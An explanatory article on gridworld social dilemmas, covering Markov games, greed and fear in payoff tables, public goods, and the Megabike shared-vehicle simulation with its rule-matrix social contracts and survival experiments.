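# Gridworld simulations of shared vehicles, scarce resources and collective risk

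## What is a gridworld social dilemma?

A gridworld social dilemma is a simulation in which several agents act on a grid of cells. Each agent does better by leaving the work to the others, but all of them do badly if nobody works. For example, when several riders share a pedal-powered vehicle, pedalling uses energy, but the vehicle carries everyone aboard, including those who don't pedal, so each rider would rather let the others do it. If nobody pedals, the vehicle stands still, rival groups get to the containers of energy first, and a threat on the grid can eliminate everyone aboard. Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) built a simulation around such a vehicle in *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* and named it the Megabike scenario.

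A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. An agent that takes a share of a group's gains without contributing to them is free riding, as when an agent rides the Megabike without helping to move it. For decades, researchers studied social dilemmas mostly with small payoff tables, where each player picks one of two options and receives a numerical payoff. In a gridworld, the players face the same conflict of interests but act within a space, one step at a time.

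### Agents, observations and rewards

A gridworld is a simulated world made of cells, in which agents move and act in discrete time steps. An agent is a decision-maker, usually a program and sometimes a person at a keyboard. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes Minigrid, a standard software library for single agents, in which each cell is empty or holds one object and the program tracks where the agent stands, which way it faces and what it carries.

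At every step the agent receives an observation, which is often only a patch of the grid around it. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such worlds, gives each agent a window of 11 by 11 cells. The agent then chooses an action from a short list. In the two games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the agent has eight options: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. It may then receive a reward, a number such as 1 for picking up an apple. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A policy may be partly random, giving each action a probability.

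### Markov games

The mathematical form behind these worlds is the Markov game. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argued for it because the older model of a single learner treats everything else as a fixed environment, and other agents who learn are not fixed. A Markov game has four parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment;
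- a set of actions for every agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action (one action from every agent);
- a reward function for every agent, which also depends on the state and the joint action.

Littman's example was a two-player version of soccer on a grid of 4 by 5 cells. Both players choose a move at the same time, and the program carries out the moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's cell, the move fails and the ball goes to the player who stood still. The same state and pair of choices can therefore lead to different results, which is why the transition function assigns probabilities to the possible next states. Neither player controls what happens next. Riders on a shared vehicle depend on each other even more, because one rider's braking changes where all of them end up.

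Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are its rewards at successive steps, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now if γ is 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, but almost nothing if γ is 0.9, the value in Littman's soccer game.

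In soccer, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward function serves for both. Littman acknowledged that this simplification rules out cooperation. A social dilemma needs a separate reward function for each agent, so that their interests can partly align and partly conflict.

### Greed and fear

When two players each either cooperate or defect (refuse to cooperate), four payoffs describe the situation. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

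- R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so both prefer mutual cooperation to being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs, not feelings. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S.

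The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known case. With the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use, put to work on two riders, it looks like this (the first number in each cell goes to the rider on the left):

| | Other rider pedals | Other rider rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Rest** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R is 3, S is 0, T is 4 and P is 1. If the other rider pedals, resting brings 4 and pedalling brings 3, and this incentive to rest is called greed. If the other rider rests, resting brings 1 and pedalling brings 0, and this incentive is called fear. Resting is better in either case, so two self-interested riders both rest and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by both pedalling.

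Some dilemmas involve only greed or only fear. Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has only greed, and the Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) has only fear. Trust is enough to solve the Stag Hunt, because a rider who is certain that the other will pedal will pedal too. In Chicken, trust makes the problem worse, because the same certainty would lead the rider to stop pedalling.

Guo and colleagues state the conditions for groups of any size by comparing the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. An agent must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when defectors exploit it. Fear is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate, and greed if they earn more when many do.

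### Public goods and common-pool resources

In larger groups, the dilemma is usually over something the members share, such as a public good, which is a benefit that everyone in the group receives regardless of who contributed to it. The Megabike's movement is a public good, at least for those aboard.

The standard laboratory version uses money. In CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom experiment, each of four players has 20 coins and decides how many to put into a common project. The project multiplies every coin by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so a coin returns 0.4 to each player, its giver included. The group gains 0.6 on the coin and the giver loses 0.6. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the outcomes are:

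| Players who give all 20 coins | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who keeps the 20 coins ends up with 12 more than by giving them, whatever the others do. If one player free rides while the other three give, the free rider ends up with 44 coins instead of 32, and each giver ends up with 8 fewer. The dilemma depends on the return per coin. If each coin given returned more than 1 to its giver, players would profit by giving, and if it returned less than 1 to the whole group, there would be no reason to give.

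This calculation shows which choice earns the most, but people evidently have motives that the payoff formula leaves out. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with the same numbers for ten rounds. In the last round, between 53 and 75 percent of their subjects gave nothing, whereas pure self-interest implies that everyone would give nothing. They also ran a version in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. A purely selfish player has no reason to spend money on that, yet people did, and in groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of the subjects gave all their coins in the last round.

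A common-pool resource poses a different problem. It is a shared stock, like a fishery or a well, that overuse can exhaust, and each unit taken is lost to others. Nobody has to contribute for it to exist, but everyone gains by taking too much. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, separates the stock (the apples now on the grid) from the flow (the apples that grow back). Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare until the program resets the game. Suppose that picking one apple now means the group loses three later ones, and that twelve agents share the loss equally. The picker gains a whole apple and loses only a quarter of one, so each agent gains by picking, and together they ruin the patch.

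A single gridworld can contain both problems. Riders who pedal provide a public good, but once they reach a container, the energy inside is scarce because no other rider can have what one rider takes. In a collective-risk dilemma, by contrast, all players risk losing what they hold unless their joint contributions reach a target.

### What a grid adds to a payoff table

Cooperating on a grid takes an agent many steps, often without seeing the whole situation, whereas in a payoff table it is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for the grid case, in which policies are classified as cooperative or uncooperative.

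Their game Gathering shows the difference. Two players collect apples on a small map. Either can fire a beam, and a player who takes two hits leaves the game for a set number of steps. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself, but once the rival is removed, the shooter can collect apples the rival might have taken. Whether a player can hit the other depends on where they both are, and each player sees only 15 cells ahead and 10 from side to side. Players can also respond to what the other is starting to do, which is impossible when two people choose from a payoff table at the same moment.

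Cooperation also becomes a matter of degree, since a player may fire the beam constantly, occasionally or never. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured how often a policy used the beam and set two thresholds. They counted policies below the lower threshold as cooperative, those above the higher one as defecting, and any in between as neither.

That classification lets the researchers recover a payoff table from the game. Agents trained where apples were plentiful or hits removed a rival only briefly learned mostly peaceful policies. Those trained where apples were scarce and hits removed a rival for longer learned aggressive ones. The researchers then paired the policies in every combination of peaceful and aggressive, and averaged the rewards to get R, S, T and P. Most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma.

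They did the same for a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance shares in the reward, and hunting together brings more. Wolfpack too yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas in some settings, along with Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Although the two games can have the same payoff structure, giving the agents a larger neural network (the part of the program that learns) increased aggression in Gathering and reduced lone hunting in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that the extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behavior, which is aiming at a rival (defection) in Gathering and coordinating with a partner (cooperation) in Wolfpack.

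The comparison covers only two network sizes and two games, so it is weak evidence for any general law about capacity and cooperation. But it is enough to justify the extra trouble of using a grid. Leibo and colleagues concede that a more realistic model would not be worth having if it led to the same conclusions as a payoff table. Here the conclusions differ, because a payoff table does not represent how difficult an action is to perform.

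### Scripted, learning and language-model agents

What a simulation can show depends heavily on where the agents' behaviour comes from.

A scripted agent follows decision rules that the experimenter wrote. In one experiment by Scott and colleagues, an agent whose energy falls below half of its capacity proposes to widen the area in which its group may look for containers, and an agent with more energy proposes to narrow it. Because the experimenter chose this behaviour, the result shows only how long a group lasts if its members follow these rules in a world with a given amount of food. An advantage of scripted agents is that the experimenter can change a single rule and see the effect. But if scripted agents cooperate, that is not evidence that cooperation would arise by itself.

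A learning agent starts without such rules and develops its behaviour through reinforcement learning, adjusting what it does to get more reward. In the method that Leibo and colleagues used, the agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, given what it observes. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. After each step, it corrects the estimate using the reward it received and the future reward it now expects. The experimenter chooses the world, the rewards and the learning method, but not the resulting policy. A result therefore shows which behaviour these incentives produce in this kind of learner.

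An agent that fails to cooperate may have learned that cooperating doesn't increase its reward, or it may never have learned to cooperate well enough to find out. What an agent learns also depends on whom it trains with. Littman used the same method to train one soccer player against a copy of itself and another against an opponent that moved at random. Against a third player with hand-written rules, the first won 76 percent of its games and the second won 26 percent, a gap he attributed partly to luck. Neither won any games against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. The agents in Leibo and colleagues' study don't reason about one another. Each treats the other as part of its environment, and the researchers claim to model only the part of cooperation that comes from habit.

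For a language-model agent, a large language model reads a description of the situation and chooses the agent's actions. The model usually gets no training in the game, but it has learned from a vast body of human writing, including a great deal about fairness, free riders and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent shares its food, that shows how this model responds to this description, not that the incentives favour sharing. A change of wording may alter the behaviour even if every payoff stays the same.

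## How do agents share one vehicle in the Megabike scenario?

The riders in the Megabike scenario are scripted agents. Scott and colleagues, at Imperial College London and King's College London, were mainly interested in the rules under which such agents might live together. They work on self-organising systems, in which programs regulate their own behaviour by rules that they agree on and can change. They wanted a setting where a group must make frequent decisions of many kinds and suffers from bad ones.

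The Megabike is modeled on real bicycles that seat several people. Each rider is an agent that can pedal, brake and steer. Several bikes compete for energy containers called lootboxes while trying to avoid a threat. A rider who runs out of energy drops out of the game. Each rider cares about how much energy it gains, how long it survives, and how much the other riders appreciate its contribution.

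Riders go wherever the bike goes until they get off, unlike players in an apple-picking game, who can walk away from their neighbours.

### The game loop

A game runs through these steps:

1. The agents negotiate over who rides with whom.
2. Each group agrees on its rules, for example how to vote and how to divide loot.
3. The group assigns roles, including at least a leader.
4. The group chooses a lootbox to head for.
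5. Each rider decides for itself whether to pedal, brake or steer.
6. The simulator applies the effects of all these actions.
7. If the bike has reached a lootbox, the group divides the contents.
8. The group may expel a member, or admit a new one if there is an empty seat.

Steps 4 to 8 make up one round. Rounds repeat until they reach a set maximum or the bike is lost, and then a new iteration starts from step 1. The game ends after a set number of iterations, or earlier if the agents reach deadlock.

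The order of the steps matters. Riders choose their actions after the group has chosen its target, so a rider who lost the vote can still brake or steer elsewhere. The group divides loot before it considers expelling anyone, so a free rider can collect its share before the others can expel it. The group sets its rules before the first round, when it knows least about how its members will behave.

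### Joining a group of strangers

Esteem and trustworthiness start at zero and build up as the agents watch one another, so an agent that joins a bike early in a game takes a risk on its companions. In later iterations, it can rely on what it has seen them do.

Scott and colleagues call this a dilemma under a "veil of (decreasing) ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know what position they would hold in their society. A rider that doesn't yet know whether it will run short of energy has a reason to accept a rule that protects riders that run short.

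After many rounds, that reason weakens. A rider with plenty of energy knows it, and can press for rules that favor high-energy riders. Experience therefore helps agents choose good companions, but may make it harder for them to agree on impartial rules. Scott and colleagues stress the gain in trust but don't test for the loss of impartiality, which follows from Rawls's argument.

### Free riding on the pedals

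The temptation to let others pedal can be strong. In an example with invented numbers, eight riders are heading for a lootbox containing 40 units of energy, which they will share equally. Each rider who pedals uses 1 unit of energy and raises the chance of arrival by 0.1.

One rider's effort therefore adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 units to what the group can expect to collect. The rider's own share of that is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit it spent. By pedalling, it loses 0.5 on average, although the group as a whole comes out 3 ahead. If the bike has no chance of arriving when nobody pedals, the expected results after paying for the effort are:

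| Riders who pedal | Chance of arrival | Each pedalling rider | Each resting rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 3 | – | 24 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

This is the public goods game again, with energy instead of coins. A rider ends up 0.5 better off by resting, whatever the others do.

The temptation not to pedal depends on the size of the group. With three riders instead of eight, each would receive a third of the extra 4 units, or about 1.3, which is more than the 1 unit that pedalling uses. With four riders, each would get back exactly what pedalling uses. Small groups have less of a free-rider problem, but they also have fewer riders to pedal when they need to escape.

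The threat changes the calculation because every rider aboard survives if the bike escapes, whereas the loot has to be divided. Suppose a rider values its own survival at 100 units, and its pedalling reduces by 0.01 the chance that the threat catches the bike. The rider then gains 1 unit from safety and 0.5 from the loot, which is more than the 1 unit it loses by pedalling. If its pedalling reduces the chance by only 0.001, it gains 0.6 in total, and resting is still better.

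Scott and colleagues describe free riding as the best strategy for both saving energy and self-preservation. The claim about self-preservation holds only if one rider's effort makes little difference to whether the bike escapes. That may well be true in a large group, but it might not be when only two or three riders are left.

### Dividing a lootbox

If a group reaches a lootbox without agreeing how to divide it, the riders may grab what they can. Scott and colleagues compare this to the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken. Each player wants to seize the prize from a rival who gives way, but if neither gives way, the resulting fight is the worst outcome for both. Agreeing on a rule in advance avoids the fight, though the riders still have to decide which rule is fair.

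Scott and colleagues draw on earlier work about "legitimate claims", the different grounds on which someone can deserve a share. Riders might share equally, by need or by effort. The choice also affects who pedals. Suppose that, in the eight-rider example, only those who pedalled share the 40 units. If k riders pedal, the chance of arrival is 0.1 × k and each of them gets 40 ÷ k on arrival. Each pedalling rider therefore gets 4 units on average and uses 1 by pedalling. A resting rider gets nothing, so everyone has a reason to pedal and the dilemma disappears.

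Riders can't see how hard the others are pedalling, so any of them can claim to have worked. A rule that rewards effort therefore needs some way to measure it.

Sharing by effort also penalizes a rider whose energy is nearly gone. It can't pedal much, so it gets little from the lootbox and has even less energy for the next round. Eventually it drops out, and the bike loses a rider who might have recovered. Sharing by need would keep that rider going, but would also reward anyone who pretended to be weak. Equal shares don't require measuring effort or need, but they create the temptation shown in the table.

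### Arguing over who must leave

At the end of a round, the group can expel a member, its harshest penalty for breaking the rules. Scott and colleagues liken the argument over whom to expel to a balloon debate, where speakers imagine they are in a sinking balloon and each argues against being thrown out. A rider may defend itself or accuse another. Since effort is hidden, a persuasive rider might stay in the group longer than one who pedals well.

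Expelling a free rider also removes someone who could have pedalled. In the illustration, when seven riders pedal and one rests, each of the seven can expect 2.5 units. If they expel the eighth, their chance of arrival stays at 0.7, but they divide the loot seven ways and can expect 3 units each. If they get the eighth to pedal instead, the chance rises to 0.8 and they can again expect 3 each. The seven can therefore expect the same energy either way. But a bike with eight working riders arrives more often and has more power to outrun the threat, so a group that also cares about survival should try to persuade a free rider to pedal before expelling it.

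A rider who pedals in half of the rounds is a harder case. With that rider aboard, the average chance of arrival is 0.75 and each of the other seven can expect 2.75 units of energy. Without it, the chance falls to 0.7, but each can expect 3 units. The seven gain energy by expelling a rider who was helping them move, because its share of the loot was larger than what its pedalling brought in. Whether they should expel it depends on how close the threat is.

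Riders may also expel the wrong agent, because they see only the bike's speed, and an exhausted rider has the same effect on it as a lazy one. Even if they expel a free rider, the agent who takes the empty seat may be another. And if the expelled agent finds a place on a rival bike, its pedalling will help that bike reach the lootboxes.

### Six areas of decision

The group needs quite a few rules to share the vehicle. Scott and colleagues sort the decisions into six areas: rule changes, role assignment, lootboxes, membership, monitoring and sanctions, and crisis response.

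A group first agrees on how to change its rules. It may decide that some rules can be changed and others cannot, in which case it needs one procedure for locking a rule and another for unlocking it. The idea comes partly from Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players make moves by changing the rules. *Self-governing systems* (2025), an article about groups made up of people and AI programs, cites Suber's observation that rules which permit unlimited changes to themselves tend towards paradox or inconsistency.

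On a Megabike, the more immediate danger is that a majority will abuse its power. Five riders out of eight could vote to split every lootbox among themselves, and a locked rule on loot would stop them. But locking the wrong rule can be fatal. In one of Scott and colleagues' experiments, groups that could widen their search for lootboxes survived longer than groups with a fixed search distance.

Every group must have a leader. The leader has what the researchers call institutionalised power, which means its declarations count because the group has agreed that they do. It might, for example, oblige everyone to pedal at a certain intensity. The riders can choose a leader by vote or by weighing the candidates' qualities, and they need a way to remove one who exploits the position. They can also save effort by giving one rider the job of steering or looking out for lootboxes, but then they depend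 on that rider's honesty. A lookout could choose not to report a lootbox it doesn't want to visit.

Riders choosing a lootbox also have to choose a voting method, and the method can decide which lootbox wins. Suppose lootbox A is rich but far away, C is small but close, and B is in between. Four riders with plenty of energy rank them A, B, C, three tired riders rank them C, B, A, and one rider ranks them B, C, A. Under plurality voting, where each rider votes for one lootbox and the most votes win, A wins with four votes. Under a Borda count, where a first place earns two points and a second place one, the same rankings give B the win with 9 points to A's 8 and C's 7.

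After the vote, the group still has to get everyone to act on the result. Riders can waste effort by accident, for example when one brakes while another pedals. Three tired riders who think A is too far away can also brake deliberately, so a majority on a shared vehicle needs at least some consent from the minority.

Membership rules determine who must follow the group's rules. They cover the grounds and procedure for expulsion, any right of appeal, and how to fill the seats of riders who were expelled or ran out of energy. *Self-governing systems* includes appeals among the features a self-governing group needs to last. On a Megabike, an appeal takes time while the bike is exposed to the threat, but a wrongful expulsion leaves it with one fewer rider.

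A group can appoint an auditor to establish how much each rider contributed, since without an audit the riders know only that someone has contributed too little. Scott and colleagues distinguish cheap audits, which are unlikely to reveal an offender, from expensive ones, which are likely to. In the illustration, a rider gains 0.5 units by resting. If an audit has a 0.5 chance of catching the rider, any penalty above 1 unit deters resting. If the chance is only 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 5 units, which is a rider's entire share of the lootbox. Getting one more rider to pedal is worth only 3 units to the group, so an audit that costs more than that each round isn't worthwhile if it deters only one free rider. The auditor may also skip the work or lie about what it found.

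Scott and colleagues therefore want the group to negotiate a graduated sanction, a punishment that grows with each repeated offence. The principle comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage common-pool resources. A mild first penalty does less harm when the auditor is mistaken, and it leaves the offender on the bike and able to pedal. But a rider who is unlikely to be caught may gain from the first few offences.

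### When emergency leadership outlasts the emergency

Voting takes time, which a group may not have when a threat is close behind. The riders can agree that one of them will make all the decisions in a crisis. This helps on a shared vehicle because eight riders steering by eight different plans could do worse than if they all followed one mediocre plan.

Scott and colleagues warn that one leader may keep control of the group after a crisis has passed, and that the crisis may never have existed. A leader who can both declare an emergency and decide when it is over has little reason to end it, especially if the same powers let it influence how loot is divided. *Self-governing systems* describes a more general form of the problem, the "iron law of oligarchy". The sociologist Robert Michels proposed in 1911 that every organisation, however democratic at the start, tends to fall under the control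 of a few people who run it in their own interest.

The Megabike makes the problem harder because the threat stays on the grid, so the emergency has no clear end and the threat is only nearer to the bike or farther away. A group could make the leader's powers lapse when the threat is, say, more than ten cells away, or after a fixed number of rounds unless the riders vote to renew them. That period has to be long enough that the riders aren't voting while the threat closes in, but short enough that the leader doesn't have time to expel the riders who would have voted against renewal.

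These safeguards are possible answers, not experimental results. Scott and colleagues measured how fast the simulator processes rules and what happens when agents can adjust one of them, but their experiments didn't include a switch to emergency leadership. They do conclude that such a group seems to need, among other things, the ability to avoid getting stuck in old arrangements.

### Steering, energy and the threat in the simulator

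Students in Imperial's 2023–24 course on self-organising multi-agent systems built the software that Scott and colleagues used. The description accompanying a copy of the code, Imperial College London's *Self-Organising Multi-Agent System* (2023), lists survival, energy and points as the agents' goals. It also shows that the program had a central server and that each team put the code for its own agents in a separate folder.

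Neither this description nor Scott and colleagues' paper gives the formulas that turn the riders' actions into movement. The paper's account of the game loop covers the whole process in a single line. It doesn't specify how the program combines several riders' steering, how much energy each action uses, or how the threat moves, all of which affect how hard it is to cooperate.

The researchers mention that riders may over-steer by duplicating one another's actions, which suggests that their steering inputs add up. Suppose the bike needs to turn 30 degrees and three riders each steer by 30. If the program adds their inputs, the bike turns 90 degrees and misses its target, so the riders would do better to let one of them steer. If the program averages them, the bike turns 30 degrees and the duplication does no harm, but one rider who steers the wrong way can pull the bike off course, and the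 others have to compensate.

The paper states that riders use some of their own energy to pedal, brake or steer, but it doesn't specify how much each action takes. One experiment gives a rough indication, since agents lasted an average of about 20 rounds with no lootboxes on the grid. That average doesn't separate riders who ran out of energy from riders whom the threat caught. The energy needed for braking may matter as much as the energy needed for pedalling, because if braking takes little energy, a rider who has lost a vote can easily hold up seven others.

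If the threat pursues the nearest bike, a group can save itself by leaving another group behind. If the threat moves at random, the other bikes have little effect on a group's safety. The incentive to pedal would differ between the two cases, even with the same lootboxes and riders.

There appears to be no published study of learning agents on a Megabike and no later experiment with scripted ones, although student projects may well exist. Members of the original team have continued to write about self-organising systems more generally, for example in *Software Engineering and Society Engineering for Self-organising Multi-agent Systems* (Pitt, Scott and colleagues, 2025). In the 2024 paper, Scott and colleagues propose learning at two points in the game. While negotiating their rules, agents could use a learning algorithm to reach a consensus that takes account of compromise and dissent. Once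 the bike was moving, they could learn to adjust those rules to their circumstances. Scott and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether an agent that had learned to live by the rules of a Megabike could apply any of this in a different scenario.

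## Can written rules replace repeated votes on a shared vehicle?

Scott and colleagues want the riders of a Megabike to agree on written rules, which they call a social contract, at the start of an iteration so that they don't have to vote on every later decision. The alternative is deliberation, in which the riders discuss and vote on each decision as it comes up. Scott and colleagues provide a way of writing the rules and run two experiments with them. Neither experiment includes a group that deliberates, so it is still unknown whether riders fare better under a contract.

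They object to constant deliberation because each discussion takes messages and computing time, and both increase with the number of riders. A group has to make decisions in six areas, some of them every round, and riders have little time to spare when the threat is near.

### Counting the votes saved

The experiments use games of 100 iterations with up to 100 rounds each. A group that deliberates once per round in each of the six areas would deliberate up to 100 × 100 × 6 = 60,000 times. With a contract, the group negotiates once per iteration, or 100 times in all.

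The 60,000 votes are an upper limit, because some matters, such as choosing a leader, normally come up once per iteration. If three areas needed a decision every round and the other three only once per iteration, the total would be 30,300. Negotiating a whole contract takes longer than holding one vote, but holding 60,000 votes would be faster overall only if each negotiation took longer than 600 votes, or longer than 120 on a bike that is lost after 20 rounds. The claim that contracts mean fewer meetings therefore looks safe.

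The program must still check the rules in each of the 10,000 rounds, but checking a rule takes only a few multiplications and no discussion.

Scott and colleagues would let the riders decide, while negotiating their rules, whether a contract should replace deliberation at all. That answers the objection that a contract cuts short a democratic process, at least for the riders who took part in the negotiation. A rider who fills an empty seat in round 50 had no say in the contract and can only accept it or stay off the bike.

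Standing rules can also emerge without such a plan. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents competing for time on one shared machine made up their own rules and cited them in later negotiations.

### Writing a rule as a matrix

Suppose the riders agree that a lootbox must lie within 100 units of the bike and that its payoff must be at least 1.5 times its distance. With d for distance and p for payoff, the rule has two clauses, d ≤ 100 and p ≥ 1.5d. Moving everything to the left-hand side gives:

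- distance clause: 1 × d + 0 × p − 100 × 1 ≤ 0
- payoff clause: 1.5 × d − 1 × p + 0 × 1 ≤ 0

The weights form a matrix with one row for each clause:

| | d | p | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance clause** | 1 | 0 | −100 |
| **Payoff clause** | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

The program multiplies each weight by the value at the head of its column, adds up the row and compares the total with zero. The column headed 1 allows a fixed number such as 100 to sit in the matrix with the other weights. A lootbox is eligible only if it passes every row. Two lootboxes show how this works:

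| Distance | Payoff | Distance clause | Payoff clause | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 40 − 100 = −60 | 60 − 70 = −10 | Yes |
| 60 | 80 | 60 − 100 = −40 | 90 − 80 = 10 | No |

The lootbox at distance 60 holds more energy and is well within 100 units, but the rule requires a payoff of 90 at that distance. A lootbox at distance 110 would fail even if it held 300 units of energy, because the rule rejects any lootbox more than 100 units away. Riders voting case by case would probably choose to pursue that one.

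Each rule also has a label for the kind of action it restricts and a marker for whether the riders may change it. The program can change a rule easily, for example by replacing −100 with −200 to double the permitted distance. Scott and colleagues contrast this with an earlier simulation of self-government whose rules were statements in Prolog, a logic programming language. That program had to withdraw a statement and assert a new one to change one parameter, and reload files to change a whole set of rules.

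A rule of this kind replaces a vote only if exactly one lootbox meets it, which is how Scott and colleagues describe a well-optimised set of rules. If another lootbox is at distance 20 with a payoff of 35, it also meets the rule, and the riders have to choose between two. If no lootbox meets the rule, the group has no target. The supply changes as bikes empty the lootboxes, so thresholds that leave one candidate in this round may leave three or none in the next.

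A possible way around this is to stack all the rules into one large matrix and have the program find the option that maximises some quantity, such as energy, within the limits. Suppose the riders choose to maximise payoff minus distance. The lootbox at distance 40 then scores 30 and the one at distance 20 scores 15, so the group heads for the farther one. Tired riders might prefer to maximise their chance of arriving at all. The riders would then disagree about the formula instead of the lootbox, but only once per iteration rather than every round.

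Other decisions are harder to turn into numbers. The group can use a matrix to check whether an accused rider was heard before being expelled, but not to judge whether the rider's defence was good.

### How much time sorting the rules saves

The first experiment measured how quickly the program checked rules. Scott and colleagues used 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rules and 1, 8, 16 or 32 agents, and ran the simulation 30 times. The program either stored the rules unsorted and checked all of them for every kind of action, or grouped them by five types of action and checked only those for the type at hand. Grouping let it skip a lootbox rule during an election, for example, and made it roughly five times faster.

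This is about what one would expect from counting multiplications. The lootbox rule above has two rows and three columns, so checking it takes 6 multiplications. With 1,000 rules of that size, making one decision of each type takes 30,000 multiplications if the rules are unsorted and 6,000 if they are sorted. The gain would be smaller in a game where nearly all the decisions and rules concerned lootboxes, because sorting would let the program skip few rules.

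Every rule in the experiment was a matrix of zeros, which passes whatever the agents do. This is a good worst-case test, because the program would normally stop at the first failed rule and here it had to check them all. But rules that never exclude anything can't affect where a bike goes, so the experiment doesn't show how contracts compare with votes. It does show that the program can handle large contracts and that sorting them gives a fivefold saving.

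### Letting riders change the search radius

In the second experiment, there was one rule and it had real consequences. A bike could consider only lootboxes within a certain radius, initially 1,000 units. Scott and colleagues put 100 agents on the grid and varied the supply from zero to 2.5 lootboxes per agent, in steps of 0.5. In one condition the radius was fixed. In the other, agents short of energy proposed each turn to widen it by 5 percent, and the rest proposed to narrow it by as much. The agents survived for approximately this long on average:

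| | No lootboxes | 2.5 lootboxes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjustable radius** | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
| **Fixed radius** | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |

Agents who could adjust the radius survived longer at every level of supply except zero, where there were no lootboxes to find and the radius made no difference. Scott and colleagues explain that the bikes used up the nearby lootboxes, which left groups with a fixed radius too few to choose from. Groups with an adjustable radius kept widening it until they had enough. Fifteen increases in a row slightly more than double the radius and more than quadruple the area inside it.

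One reported figure doesn't fit the others. Scott and colleagues write that, with an adjustable radius, each increase of 0.5 lootboxes per agent added about 20 rounds of survival. Over the five steps from zero to 2.5, survival would then rise from 20 rounds to 120, but an iteration lasts at most 100. Ending at 80 requires an average gain of 12 rounds per step. Perhaps survival rose by 20 rounds per step at first and then levelled off, but they don't say so. The gap between 40 and 80 rounds is large in any case.

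The cause of the gap is less clear. The adjustable rule mainly lets agents look further, and the experiment had no group with a wider fixed radius, such as 3,000 units. If such a group had also lasted 80 rounds, the advantage would have come from the wider radius, not from being able to change the rule. The experiment also had no group without a limit. A search radius can only remove options, and riders free to vote for any lootbox on the grid would not have run into the shortage that the fixed radius caused. The result is therefore at least as much a warning about contracts as an argument for them. Where lootboxes were most plentiful, agents stuck with a badly chosen limit survived half as long as agents who could change it.

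Frequent changes also bring back some of the work that a contract is meant to save. If the riders reconsider the radius every round, a game of 100 iterations can contain up to 10,000 decisions about it. These decisions take little effort in this experiment, because the agents are scripted and each proposal follows from one comparison of energy levels, but riders who had to persuade one another would be deliberating again.

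### Testing a rule before adopting it

A group could avoid some bad rules by testing them first. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing rules that restrict what agents may do. In its simplest example, two agents start in opposite corners of a grid of 2 by 2 cells and want to swap places. If they enter the same cell, they collide and get nothing. Without a rule, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision. If both may move only clockwise, each reaches its goal and gets a reward of 1.

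The method first calculates each agent's best plans, assuming the others do nothing, and the reward E that the agent would then expect. It then searches for the combination of these plans that is worst for the agent when everyone acts at once. Even then, the agent keeps at least a fraction α of E, so a rule guarantees it α × E. In an invented example, a strict rule with E = 10 and α = 1 guarantees 10 points. A looser rule with E = 16 and α = 0.7 guarantees 11.2, which is better for that agent, although the rule leaves more room for interference.

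A safe rule can do more harm than good in some conditions. Fernandez and colleagues tried a "go slow" rule on longer grids, where slow moves were reliable but carried twice the penalty of fast ones, and fast moves could go astray. The rule helped when two agents passed each other in opposite lanes and fast moves were unreliable. When the agents swapped corners without a clockwise rule, going slow only added to the total penalty. When they followed the clockwise rule and fast moves were unreliable, going slow helped on short grids but did harm on long ones.

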